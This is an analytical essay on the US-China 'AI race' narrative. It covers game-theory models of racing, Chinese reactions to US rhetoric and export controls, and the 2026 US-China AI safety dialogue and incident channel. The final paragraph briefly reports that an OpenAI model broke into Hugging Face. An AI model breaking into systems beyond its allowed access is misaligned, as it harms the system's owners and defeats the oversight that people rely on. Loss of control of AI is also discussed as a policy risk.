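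Fear of the technology may not restrain any state. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players keep racing no matter how large the potential catastrophe is, if the winner gains a sizeable advantage and the catastrophe would hit everyone. They race because holding back does not protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes. This differs from the usual economic result that investors wait when a mistake would be very costly.

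### The self-fulfilling argument

The game theorists assume that states are already hostile to each other, but critics of the race narrative think that talk of a race creates the hostility. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, pointed out that Chinese leaders also hear what AI companies tell Washington. In this account, Chinese leaders see American officials adopt the race narrative, conclude that falling behind would mean permanent subjugation, and decide to race. Americans then treat China's efforts as proof that the narrative was true.

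Werner shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage. The essay accepts that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed and Washington were not. But Werner thought the evidence in 2024 suggested that China was about a year behind.

*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar case using game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, an American official can't treat China's choice as fixed, and the advantage of racing may disappear.

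There is already strong evidence that American officials adopted the narrative. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. But officials' actions have been less consistent than their language. The same paper notes that a government determined to win above all else would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

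### What Beijing heard

Chinese leaders noticed when the US AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Three days after its release, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan in Shanghai and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. The columnist Thorbecke reported Li's warning that AI could become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quoted an analyst who saw two camps forming.

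China could not have drafted its international plan in the three days after Trump's was released, so the timing doesn't show that it was a reply. Just Security argues that the connection goes further back, and that China's image as a champion of cooperation formed in opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. In his keynote speech at the same conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping criticized the "overextension of the concept of national security" without naming the United States, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

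These speeches show that Beijing was using the American narrative to its advantage. China wants developing nations to adopt its AI, and it benefits when its rival talks openly about dominance. Chinese complaints therefore call for caution, because they can be sincere and still serve to promote Chinese AI. American officials' language also hurt the United States diplomatically, whether or not China decided to race.

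### Whether China decided to race

The evidence is weakest for the claim that hearing the narrative leads states to race. The best-known support comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2025 just as Trump's plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

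This is one unnamed person's opinion, relayed by Sacks and then a journalist, but it is useful because it describes how the harm might occur. American talk of dominance could weaken the people in China who argue for caution, even if it doesn't change Xi's mind. The participant did not say that China had begun racing toward AGI or had removed any guardrails.

Events over the next year suggest the opposite. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. The speech also called for new laws, systems to monitor risks and plans for emergencies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies could release. Arcesati cautioned that "control" has many meanings in Chinese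 policy, including political control, and doubted that Chinese leaders shared Western worries about AI pursuing its own goals. Even so, people who wanted guardrails had more official language to quote than a year earlier.

Chinese planning documents mostly treat AI as a tool for improving the economy, and they also offer little sign that Beijing has adopted Washington's view of AI as a race for dominance. The March 2026 five-year plan did say that China would "explore development paths" for general AI, but that is mild wording for a plan released eight months after Washington announced such a race.

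*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* (October 2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It finds that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, but adds that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. For this prediction the paper cites Werner's essay, which is itself an argument about what China might do. The prediction could still come true, but it is hard to test because outsiders could not tell a secret program from no program.

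China has responded far more clearly to export controls. Werner lists its restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. These Chinese decisions did follow American ones, but Beijing was reacting to the loss of chips, which would have hurt China regardless of the rhetoric around the controls. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so the state was paying for a domestic chip industry well before the 2022 controls.

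### How the narrative confirms itself

Americans who already believe in a race with China will count a good Chinese model as a move in it, even if China has not decided to race and the company released the model for ordinary commercial reasons. When DeepSeek released R1, Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI order. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused what Samm Sacks called a firestorm among American policymakers. At the Shanghai conference, Moonshot was looking for customers from a plain booth, where visitors who followed it on social media could win free use of its models.

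The narrative can also make cooperation look like weakness. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reported that Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking right into a Chinese propaganda campaign. This is unusually direct evidence of a company-funded group using the Chinese threat to argue against cooperation, though Kelly's remark was unlikely to change Sanders's mind.

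### Attack instead of a race

A country that believes it is losing a decisive race could also try to stop the leader. Werner worried that China might disrupt the production of advanced chips or move against Taiwan, which makes many of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* likewise counts war among the three dangers of a race, along with the United States losing and people losing control of the AI.

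The paper gives good reasons for doubting that either country would attack. Both have nuclear weapons, and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason depends on leaders remaining skeptical, so a company that convinces governments it is about to build a decisive technology removes some of that protection, even if it says nothing about China. The danger would be greatest if Beijing believed the claim and Washington appeared determined to use the advantage.

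### China's own reasons, and the case for a lead

In Werner's loop, American companies play a large role in shaping Chinese policy, but there are simpler explanations for that policy. China's 2017 AI plan came before most of the companies' lobbying. Its leaders want economic growth and face an aging population, so they would pursue AI even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race. They also compete openly for influence, and a more modest American tone would not have ended that competition. Schaefer describes the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology.

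According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in mid-May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that they could do so only because the United States was ahead. The race models lend his claim some support, since a leader with a comfortable margin can take precautions that would be too risky for one whose rivals are close.

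Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers nearly the opposite explanation in the DigiChina collection. Lu writes that Beijing treated the safety of Chinese models as a distant problem while they lagged, and took more interest as they approached the frontier. Both explanations could be right, since Washington may have been willing to talk because it was ahead, and Beijing because it was no longer far behind. The timing fits Lu's explanation slightly better, because the two governments reached their agreement in September, two months after K3 brought China closer.

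If Bessent is right that Washington negotiates only when it feels secure, then companies that exaggerate how close China is to catching up make negotiation less likely when officials believe them. Anyone who accepts his reasoning should therefore want an accurate estimate of the gap and worry about companies that understate it.

Alarming assessments of the technology itself can serve cooperation between states as well as rivalry, because no government gains when a rival loses control of an AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* notes that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Anthropic warned about Mythos five weeks before Bessent's interview, and in the week of the interview Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposed a global system for governing AI that China could join. Fourteen months earlier, Lehane had used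 the threat from China to support a long list of requests. Nobody has shown that either company's statements led to the talks.

### What became of the talks

Bessent led the American side in preparatory talks on trade and AI in September (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Chinese officials described the exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington and, according to China's account of the meeting, told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

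The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use that term for the technology. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

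The race narrative did not prevent an agreement, but it seems to have limited this one. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was giving the race as his reason for doing less about safety, as critics of the narrative had predicted. Like his decision to call off the signing in May, his statement doesn't show who gave him the idea.

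On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next meeting to take place in Shenzhen around a summit of Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. He said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep people in control of the technology.

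Sharing test methods is a sensible place to start. It could make both countries' models safer without requiring either to reveal how good its best unreleased model is. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that revealing this could be dangerous in a close race. If both countries used the same tests on public models, it would be harder for them to disagree about the gap between their models and harder for companies to exaggerate it.

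The incident channel was less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen afterward. For example, OpenAI eventually disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face that summer, but nobody outside the two governments could say whether a similar incident would now require alerting Beijing.
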